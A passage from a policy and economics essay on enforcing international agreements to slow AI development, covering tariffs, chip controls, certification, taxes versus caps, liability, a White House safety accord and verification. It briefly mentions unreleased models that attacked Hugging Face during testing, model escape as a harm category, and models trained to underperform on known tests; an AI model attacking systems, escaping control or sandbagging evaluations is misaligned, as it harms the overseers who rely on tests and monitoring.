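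A club founded by the European Union alone achieves 33 per cent of the optimal reduction in emissions, and clubs with other founders achieve up to 68 per cent. If the EU and the United States found the club together, every country joins at carbon prices up to $53 a ton, and world emissions fall by 18.6 per cent. If China is also a founder, every country joins at prices up to $89, and emissions fall by 28 per cent.

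The penalties in this model are credible because they are the tariffs that transfer the most from outsiders to members. Outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour choose the highest carbon price at which every country still joins, so members never have to impose the tariffs. The founders can therefore set a stricter rule the more they can hurt countries that refuse it.

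These results come from a model, because no such club exists. The model assumes that the founders follow their own rule, although in practice each would be tempted to relax it. Mavroidis and Tarr propose a club that also charges rising tariffs on members that miss their targets.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU to let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before deployment and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related proposal for a coalition of democracies, which it argues would make safety a condition of profit.

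How well this works depends on the size of the coalition's market. The developer in the first example gained a net $5 billion by shortening its safety work. If it had sales of $20 billion and lost sales were the only penalty, the coalition would have to account for more than a quarter of those sales to deter it. But the coalition would lose access to the developer's models, which its own businesses may depend on. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the EU about 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). One adviser told a meeting in Ottawa that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen" (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

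The United States could also cut off access first. In June 2026 it used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic security reasons. Leicht writes in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the government did not seriously consider the effect on its allies.

Like a carbon border tax, a test at the border also reaches only what crosses the border. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, and a company could keep building dangerous systems for its own use while selling safe ones abroad. The audits that LaForge and Orr want could close this gap only if they cover everything a company trains, not just the products it exports.

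### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It publishes standards and sends teams of experts from other countries to check whether each country has the required laws and enforces them. If they find serious gaps, FATF may put the country on a public "grey list" until it completes an agreed plan to fix them. FATF also asks its members to take countermeasures against countries on a shorter "black list", where Iran and North Korea have spent many years.

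Banks impose most of the penalty. They check customers from a listed country more closely or stop dealing with them, partly because American regulators punish banks that fail to stop money laundering. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle such a case. No government has to decide to punish the listed country, so the threat doesn't depend on a government's willingness to start a trade war.

Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (International Monetary Fund, 2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Some of this very large effect may reflect other problems that listed countries have. An earlier study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect on international banking. The evidence that listing changes laws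 is better. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime sooner than others did. Researchers would find it much harder to measure whether this reduces money laundering.

Jurisdictional certification would apply trade penalties to AI. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries, rather than companies, as having adequate rules for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries to keep its certificate. Each member would therefore have its own reason to impose the restrictions, because otherwise it would lose its certificate and face them itself. Because inspectors would examine a government's regulator, they would also need to see less of what companies want to keep secret.

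Some businesses would have to play the part of the banks for the market to enforce such a list. Chip makers, cloud companies and insurers are the obvious candidates, but they would take the list seriously only if ignoring it exposed them to large fines or lawsuits.

A country could also get its certificate by adopting laws that do little about the danger. China already requires AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment before release, and more than 700 models had undergone one by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. Inspectors who only checked for a review before release would have to approve China, whether or not its reviews address the loss of control over AI.

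The FATF has been weakest with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine had asked it to. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on a list. A similar list for AI may therefore work on countries that host data centres or resell chips, but probably not on the two that build the most capable models.

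### Leverage over a country that makes its own chips

A rival with frontier developers needs a much larger penalty to make it join. If the ten-country example includes a prize worth 10 for winning the race, the last country outside gains 10.5 by not joining, compared with 1.5 without the prize. A tariff would have to cost that country seven times as much to bring it in. Restricting its chips would reduce its chance of winning as well as costing it money. If losing chips halved that chance, the gain from staying out would fall by 5, before counting any other penalty.

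The penalty also has to take effect before the race is over. Gan argues that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. For example, a tariff that starts to hurt after two years would come too late to counter a breakthrough that takes six months.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides.

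Such a threat works only if it is conditional, because a country that will lose access to chips whatever it does gains nothing by joining. Amodei's chip controls have this problem because they are meant to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. To use the controls as leverage, the United States would have to offer to relax them if China accepted limits and let others verify its compliance. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that in the past governments never treated export controls as something to bargain with, and changed them only when the threat, the technology or the adversary's behaviour changed.

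American policy has since become more like bargaining, but it has been inconsistent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States began considering each application to sell China chips at the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of refusing automatically. In November it restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting abroad. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that the rule came out hours before Trump left for Asia, where American and Chinese officials were to discuss AI safety protocols and common testing standards. Neither step depended on China accepting a limit on its AI.

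In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin expects majorities of both parties in the new Congress to support tighter chip controls, and thinks the controls would strengthen the American position in treaty talks. They would do so only if the president could lift them or Congress promised to repeal them in return for a deal. Otherwise, the controls would make refusing a deal more harmful to China but give it little reason to accept one.

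China can retaliate against penalties. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, and Washington delayed a major expansion of export controls as part of a one-year truce (The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025)). According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration then avoided responding to Chinese cyberespionage with new controls or sanctions for fear of upsetting the truce. China's leaders have therefore seen the United States drop a penalty to avoid retaliation. The November rule shows that the United States will still act, although GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says the rule was designed not to antagonise China too much.

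Chip controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that they raised costs for Chinese developers, who responded by building models that need less computing power and writing software that uses their existing chips more efficiently. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China's plan for a domestic supply chain is much older than the controls, and that Beijing wants foreign chips only to fill gaps. China has told its chip factories to buy half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. Selling China more chips would therefore probably not persuade it to stop making its own.

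Restricting chips gives leverage for now, since Chinese companies still smuggle American chips and rent them abroad, but that leverage will shrink. Suppose a country would lose 4 units of benefit today if it were cut off from foreign chips, and its own chip factories reduce that loss by a fifth each year. After five years the loss would be about 1.3, which wouldn't deter a country that gains 1.5 by leaving the agreement. By then, an agreement that relied on chips would need another penalty, or its members would have to be better off staying even without one.

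Wider trade restrictions would remain effective for longer because China needs foreign markets as well as foreign chips, but they would also cost more. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, former US ambassador to Russia Michael McFaul estimates that a complete economic break with China would cost American businesses over $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He adds that China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on China. A joint threat from the United States, Europe and Japan would therefore be much stronger than one from the United States alone.

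If the United States and China agreed, they could put heavy pressure on other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that a coalition led by the two countries would enforce, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions. These measures might deter a third country that depends on foreign chips, but they would not settle how to respond if the United States or China broke the rules.

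### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate against one another's goods, so a club's tariff on non-members would normally break WTO rules. Nordhaus proposed changing those rules to allow such tariffs. Mavroidis and Tarr reply that the only two amendments ever passed took about twenty years each.

Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country restrict trade to protect human life or health, or to conserve natural resources that can run out. In a dispute over shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles, the WTO held that an importing country has to accept goods from countries that achieve the same protection by different rules. Mavroidis and Tarr think their climate club would pass this test because members can cut emissions however they like, though they admit the law is unsettled.

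A safety test for imported AI products fits trade law's exception for protecting life and health fairly well if it treats domestic and foreign developers alike and accepts other countries' equivalent tests. Certification would be harder to defend if it required every country to copy American or European law. A tariff on all of a country's exports, the kind of penalty Nordhaus's club depends on, is the hardest to defend because taxing goods such as shoes does nothing directly to make the country's AI safer.

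Governments that restrict chips usually rely on a separate exception for national security. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge its national security. WTO panels have claimed the right to review such arguments, but the WTO's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since late 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing. In practice, retaliation constrains large countries more than WTO law does.

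Domestic law can be a greater constraint on tariff threats. The US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in 2026, and his administration had to begin new investigations under another statute to restore them, according to Mint's *Trump shifts US-China strategy on trade to dealmaking* (2026). A court may cancel a tariff that a president threatens without clear authority from Congress.

### Paying countries to hold back

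Some countries would lose from an agreement even if nobody cheated. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China has good reasons to refuse a slowdown, because it is closing the gap in AI models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and China expects a 40 per cent chance of winning if the race continues but only 20 per cent if an agreement freezes today's positions. Joining would reduce China's expected winnings by 2 and raise those of the United States by the same amount. The United States could pay China 2 and be no worse off in the contest, and both countries would still benefit from the lower risk.

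Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of what advanced AI produces. It can be money, computing power or access to models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States accepts monitoring of its AI development to avoid a war with China. In that scenario, China might also receive the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of the economic growth they bring.

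Sharing can also weaken the incentive to race. In Tan's example, where the follower gets 0.2 of the prize, a state would rather deploy first than follow once the prize exceeds about 2.1. If the follower gets 0.4 instead, the prize has to exceed 6.25. If the two share equally, no prize is large enough, because the follower gets the same as the leader without paying to deploy.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any profits above a very high level, measured as a share of world output. The money would go to the public or to those who had lost most. The promise costs a company almost nothing unless it becomes extraordinarily rich, so it is easy to sign but provides little incentive now. A company or country that has just won the AI race may also be too powerful for anyone to make it keep its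 promise. Forethought describes this worry about a deal in which America's allies supply chips in exchange for access to frontier AI, and suggests giving the allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its word.

Payments can also reward bad behaviour. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying a powerful greenhouse gas left over from making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have made extra refrigerant to have more gas to destroy. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. If a country could get paid for stopping a frontier AI project, others might start one to get the same payment. The Multilateral Fund guarded against similar behaviour by refusing to pay for converting factories built after July 1995. An AI fund could likewise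 pay only for stopping projects that existed before the negotiations began.

### The Pigouvian matchmaker

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary, self-funding scheme for companies. A "matchmaker" would find pairs of developers that could gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries, arrange the deal, charge both developers a fee and spend the money on alignment research. The public would get safer AI in return for the faster development that these deals bring.

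Suppose two developers could gain 5 each by cooperating, but would together have to spend 12 on finding out what to share, writing a contract and checking that the other keeps to it. They wouldn't cooperate on their own. If the matchmaker does this work for a total fee of 4, which goes to research, each developer gains 3. Like Kapelko, this example ignores the matchmaker's own costs.

The fee is a Pigouvian tax on the extra danger, because cooperation brings powerful AI sooner and leaves less time to make it safe. It should equal

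extra chance of an unsafe system × damage if the system is unsafe

If the fee exceeds 10, the developers won't make the deal, which is the right outcome because the deal would do more harm than good. But the matchmaker has to estimate both numbers, and the developers will push for low estimates.

The scheme is more fragile once two developers know each other, because each keeps 5 instead of 3 if they deal directly at no cost. Kapelko answers that the matchmaker would exclude any developer it caught doing this, and that developer would lose 3 on each future deal. With one possible deal a year and certain detection, the threat of exclusion deters cheating if the arrangement has more than a 40 per cent chance of continuing each year.

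That calculation assumes that developers who are excluded stop cooperating. Two that already know how to work together could continue without the matchmaker and earn 5 a year instead of 3. Exclusion would then hurt them only if they also needed other partners and those partners refused to deal with them. Kapelko expects the few frontier developers to shun cheats together, but each would have a reason to keep working with a cheat that had something valuable to offer.

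Kapelko proves that, if the fund's money makes AI safer without making it more capable, the fund eventually eliminates the "suicide region", in which rivals race at an expected loss. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the time this takes by only about 30 per cent. The fund has to start early because rivals may reach the danger before it has eliminated this region.

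If too much of the research also speeds up capabilities, the result reverses, and making more deals cannot fix this. In a stricter version of the model, even a small spillover into capabilities means that adding more deals eventually does harm. Kapelko proposes that the matchmaker publish a measure of how closely each project's results track general capability and refuse projects that score above a limit. He accepts that there is no agreed way yet to draw this line for interpretability research.

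The fee also applies only to the speed that cooperation adds. A developer that races alone and a government that runs its own secret project both pay nothing.

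## What to limit, and whether by tax, cap or liability

The matchmaker's fee applies to cooperation rather than danger, so it misses developers that race alone. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI project directly, so an agreement has to limit something related to danger. Developers then have a reason to do more of whatever the agreement leaves out. For example, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, both put more warheads on each missile.

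### Possible limits

Most proposals start with training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the calculations run on expensive chips from a few suppliers, so outsiders have some chance of estimating the total. But nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. The treaty proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews would start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a 10,000-fold difference.

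*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered it. But a fixed limit loosens as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, then after two years a model trained at the limit would match one that takes 9 × 10^24 today, more than twice R1's total. The draft treaty therefore also bans some research into better algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre. Developers can also spend more compute after the main training, or while the model answers questions, and experts disagree about whether a limit should count that compute.

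The common rule in Gan's model limits the share of compute that goes to capability research. This follows the speed of development more closely than a limit on single training runs, because it includes the experiments between runs. But the limit loosens over time. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that cuts its research share from 50 to 10 per cent will regain its original research compute in 14 months. Developers could also pass off capability research as safety research or customer service, since all three run on the same chips.

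A limit on capability targets the danger more directly, but it depends on tests that researchers still consider immature. Small changes to the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Testing a finished model also can't prevent an accident during training, and developers could train models to do badly on tests they know about.

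Deployment is easier to observe, because companies announce what they sell. A bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would give the US National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 if necessary, to examine powerful models before release. This review could stop criminals from getting a dangerous product, but it would not cover models that a company keeps for its own research.

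The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a slowdown or shutdown, has a similar gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That attack began in a test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. The bill's largest fine is $20 million a day, for defying an emergency order. The developer in the first example made a net gain of $5 billion by rushing a release, which would take 250 days of such fines to cancel.

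A rule on safety effort could require developers to devote a minimum amount of money or compute to safety. Inspectors can measure that amount more easily than they can tell whether it reduces the danger, and the rule would not stop developers from speeding up development.

An agreement could also cap the estimated risk. In the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors estimate each company's risk of catastrophe and the government sets the maximum. Each company can then choose its mix of delay and safety work. But if one assessor puts a project's risk at 0.5 per cent and another at 5 per cent, a cap of 1 per cent allows or forbids the project depending on who assesses it. The company will therefore look for the more lenient assessor.

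Anthropic's draft bill for Congress uses a threshold of this kind. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape, and a federal judge would have to agree. The leading developers have disclosed no incident that did that much harm. But the threshold refers to possible harm, so a court could find that a model exceeded it before anyone got hurt.

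### Taxes and caps when costs are uncertain

Once governments have chosen what to limit, they can put a price on it or set a maximum. If they knew exactly what restraint would cost developers, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when they don't know:

advantage of a tax over a cap = *σ*² × (*c* − *d*) / (2*c*²)

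Here *c* is how quickly a developer's gain from one more unit of research falls as it does more research, *d* is how quickly the damage from one more unit rises, and *σ*² is the variance of the government's error in estimating that gain. A cap is better than a tax when *d* is larger than *c*.

Suppose the government expects the gain from one more unit of research to start at 20 and fall by 1 with each unit, so *c* = 1. The true gain is either 5 higher or 5 lower at every point, with equal probability. At 10 units, the expected gain and the damage from one more unit are both 10, so the government can set a tax of 10 per unit or a cap of 10 units. In the table, the loss is how much worse off society is than it would be with the best amount of research.

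| | Damage rises steeply (*d* = 4) | Damage rises slowly (*d* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount, if the gain is high or low | 11 or 9 | 14 or 6 |
| Amount under the tax | 15 or 5 | 15 or 5 |
| Amount under the cap | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss from the tax | 40 | 0.6 |
| Average loss from the cap | 2.5 | 10 |

Under the tax of 10 per unit, the developer keeps doing research until one more unit would gain it only 10. If research turns out to be more profitable than expected, it does 15 units. If damage rises steeply with the amount of research, the last unit does about 30 in damage, but the developer pays only 10 in tax on it. If damage rises slowly, the extra research is mostly worthwhile, and the cap prevents it.

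Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice of instrument matter more, but it doesn't change which one is better. If the government's error were 10 instead of 5, the tax's disadvantage in the steep case would grow from 37.5 to 150.

The usual argument for capping AI development is that damage rises steeply near some dangerous level of capability. This argument holds if governments know where that level is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units of research, each unit adds the same 1 per cent chance of crossing it. Expected damage then rises at a constant rate, so *d* is zero and a tax is better under the formula.

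But the formula also assumes that errors about gains are unrelated to errors about damage. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that a cap does better when the two rise and fall together. In the slow case above, suppose that whenever the gain from each unit is 5 higher or lower than expected, the damage is too. The best amount is then 10 units either way, so the cap is right and the tax causes an average loss of 15.6. AI research probably fits this pattern, since a discovery that makes research unexpectedly productive makes models both more valuable and more dangerous. This is a stronger reason for a cap than the possibility of a threshold whose location nobody knows.

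In Gan's model, a tax on each developer equal to the harm its risk does to its two rivals would remove only the hazard externality, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 33 per cent. To reach the 6 per cent achieved under the common rule, the tax would also have to cancel what a developer gains by getting ahead of its rivals, and nobody has measured that gain.

One advantage of a tax in a treaty is that governments can negotiate a single rate instead of a quota for each country, which is partly why Nordhaus built his climate club around a carbon price. A common rate also doesn't fix each country's share of research in advance. But a government can collect the tax and return the money to its developers as cheap electricity or research grants, and other countries would find this hard to prove.

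### Compute prices and safety subsidies

A tax on all compute raises the cost of safety work as well as capability research, so it could make models less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competition between developers of a dangerous technology, who decide how much to spend on safety. In the model, when developers are alike, a higher price for compute promotes safety only if performance scales faster than safety as they use more inputs.

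Suppose quadrupling compute quadruples a model's performance but only doubles the effectiveness of safety work. If a tax leads every developer to use a quarter as much compute for both, performance falls by three quarters and safety by half, so safety per unit of performance rises. If safety responds more strongly to compute than performance does, the same tax lowers that ratio. The tax is therefore more promising if safety research depends mainly on people and time. American chip controls differ because they raise the price of compute for only one side.

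Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of disaster as low as anyone likes. It is often better to subsidise the more productive developer. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, meaning that it thinks safety is harder to achieve, usually helps too. But subsidising one that is only somewhat more productive or safety-conscious can often increase the risk.

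A likely reason is that a modest subsidy makes the race closer or more intense without deciding it, and rivals respond by cutting their own safety work. A government might pay a subsidy large enough to decide a race at home, but China would hardly help pay for an American victory. Between rival states, the money could more plausibly go to a joint project.

### Why liability is weak against catastrophes

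Under a liability rule, the government doesn't have to choose a limit in advance. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it does can look for the cheapest precautions itself, and it knows its own models better than a regulator does. Liability works well for ordinary accidents but fails when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

In the earlier example, a company worth 500 had a 1 per cent chance of doing 3,000 in damage. Suppose a precaution costs 6 and halves that chance. It prevents an expected loss of 15 but saves the company only 2.5, so the company doesn't take it. The worst outcomes may also leave no victims to sue and no court to hear their case. A developer that expects either to become very rich or to die with everyone else can ignore liability.

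One response is to make developers buy insurance. If an insurer had to cover the full 3,000 and could check whether the company took the precaution, taking it would lower the premium by 15, so the company would spend the 6. If the cover stopped at 1,000, the premium would fall by only 5 and the company would again skip the precaution. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance and contribute to one another's losses after a serious accident, which gives each a reason to care how the others run their plants. The insurance and contributions together would provide about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at over 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times as much.

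Under the main convention on liability for oil spills, member countries require ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil, including foreign ships that enter their ports, to prove that they are insured. A similar rule could make foreign AI companies buy insurance before they sell in a member's market. But insurers set premiums for tankers using a long record of spills, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

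In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. When an AI system does limited harm that could have been far worse, the court would make the developer pay for the risk of the worse outcome as well as the harm done. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of a similar accident costing only $100 million. For the developer's expected punitive damages to equal $1 billion, the court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident.

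Punitive damages for near misses get around the problem that nobody can collect after a catastrophe, and they would make an incident like the attack on Hugging Face expensive even though it did little economic damage. But the court would have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and here they would be 1,000 times. Penalties this large would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which an agreement on incident reporting needs them to disclose.

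Liability between states has worked for small sums. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had claimed. No court could have forced the Soviet Union to pay, and a government facing a claim for billions would have much more reason to refuse.

### The White House accord

The American government has so far chosen to act on safety effort, and to do so without a tax, cap or new liability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of controls and audits:

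- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

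Gan finds that such an agreement does not change the incentive to race. To see how much extra safety work could achieve by itself, he raises the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety above the 5 per cent in his main scenario.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute racing developers spend on capability research | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule on speed |
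|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Even a fivefold increase in safety work leaves the probability above one half. By Gan's formulas, it would be about 46 per cent if developers kept to their old speed, so going faster cancels around 8 percentage points of the improvement. Most of the remaining danger comes from how fast they were already racing. The accord doesn't require 25 per cent, or any other amount, of safety work, so these figures probably overstate its benefit.

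Still, a fall from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent would be a very large benefit if achieved without a treaty. Gan doesn't model the audits themselves, so his results don't show whether they would find problems or get companies to fix them. Audits also produce information that governments would need to set a limit on risk or capability, and they train people who could later enforce one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed at the signing that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That confidence could also reduce the pressure for stricter rules, which may be part of the appeal for companies.

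The accuracy of audits depends a great deal on who pays for them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. AI auditors don't yet have a fixed standard like the one for smoke and waste water in Gujarat, so AI companies that hire their own auditors may have even more room to influence the result.

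The administration has since added dates to the accord, none of which concerns the pace of development. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

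Companies have a legal reason to leave the pace of AI development out of their agreements. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" development, and even joint safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Congress may start by making audits compulsory. OpenAI has endorsed a bill that would require them (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), and Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Members of both parties support compulsory rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the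 scope and timing of those rules uncertain. Compulsory audits would stop a developer from saving money by skipping them, but each developer would still choose how fast to develop its models. Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors comes closest to a common rule on pace among the measures under discussion in Washington.

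## Checking that others comply

A developer could promise to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its own research, then use it sooner without rivals noticing. A government could help its developers do this. An agreement therefore needs verification, a way for parties to check that others comply. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that a country might have to prove, such as the size of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the uses of a finished model.

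### The gain from cheating

A country that cheats gains something for every month it goes undetected. When the others find out, they stop complying too, and it loses the benefits of the agreement. Cheating pays when

gain per month × months until detection > loss when the agreement collapses

Suppose the country would lose 24 if the agreement collapsed. The table shows the country's net result from cheating if a month of secret progress is worth 2, and if it is worth 4.

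| Months until detection | Net result at 2 a month | Net result at 4 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −18 | −12 |
| 6 | −12 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 24 |
| 18 | 12 | 48 |

If a country gains 2 a month by breaking the agreement, inspectors have to catch it within a year to deter it. If AI research speeds up and a month becomes worth 4, they have only six months. A steady chance of detection has the same effect as a fixed deadline. With a chance of one in twelve each month, detection takes 12 months on average, so any higher chance deters a country that gains 2 a month.

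Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a country of cheating. If the chance of this is 2 per cent a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 70 per cent. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would probably not last that long, even if everyone complied.

### When knowing more about a rival adds to the danger

AI companies often keep new models in-house for months, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before release to their model of two companies. During the lag, new capability stays hidden and brings neither profit nor risk. A longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In their earlier example, a company that secretly races for six months builds enough extra capability to raise its profits by about 5 per cent, or about 10 per cent if it races for a year.

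Their other 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, studies the speed of monitoring. In its model, a company may stop in the hope that its rival will follow, but it has less reason to stop if the rival takes months to notice.

In other models, knowing the teams' positions can increase risk. Suppose two teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues get nothing from losing. A team that knows it is 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 if it wants to be sure of winning, while a team that knows it is 0.8 ahead can choose up to 0.8. If neither team knows its own or its rival's position, both choose 0.5. Knowledge therefore makes a close race more dangerous and a one-sided race safer. Because the average gap is one third, knowledge raises the overall chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, as noted earlier. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find conditions in which states that know each other's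 position take more risk.

The results differ because Armstrong's teams learn who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival is keeping to a limit. Armstrong's teams have promised nothing and choose their safety level once, so news of a close rival only shows them how much safety they must give up to win, which can intensify the race. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see, and each keeps pacing because the other could respond if it stopped. Two rivals therefore can't keep a limit unless each knows whether the other is keeping it.

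An inspectorate could therefore report whether a country is within the limit and keep the details of its models secret. In practice, it is hard to prove compliance without revealing some of those details. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. If the agreement later collapsed, each side would also start the new race knowing more about how close the other was.

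### How long inspections can hold an agreement together

The calculation above assumes that the other country can still respond when it discovers the cheating. If 12 months of secret work is enough to win the race, detection in the thirteenth month comes too late. Gan calls the time available to respond the "response window". In his companion paper on agreements between countries, he works out how this window changes during a pause.

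In his example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop capability research and continue safety research. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, and 1 if it is, because the other country then restarts its capability research. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is about 2.5, the same as from complying. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss two violations out of three.

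A government might think a 68 per cent chance of successful cheating is too high. By Gan's formulas, cutting it to 10 per cent would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause. Neither would pay that, because the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each country than racing.

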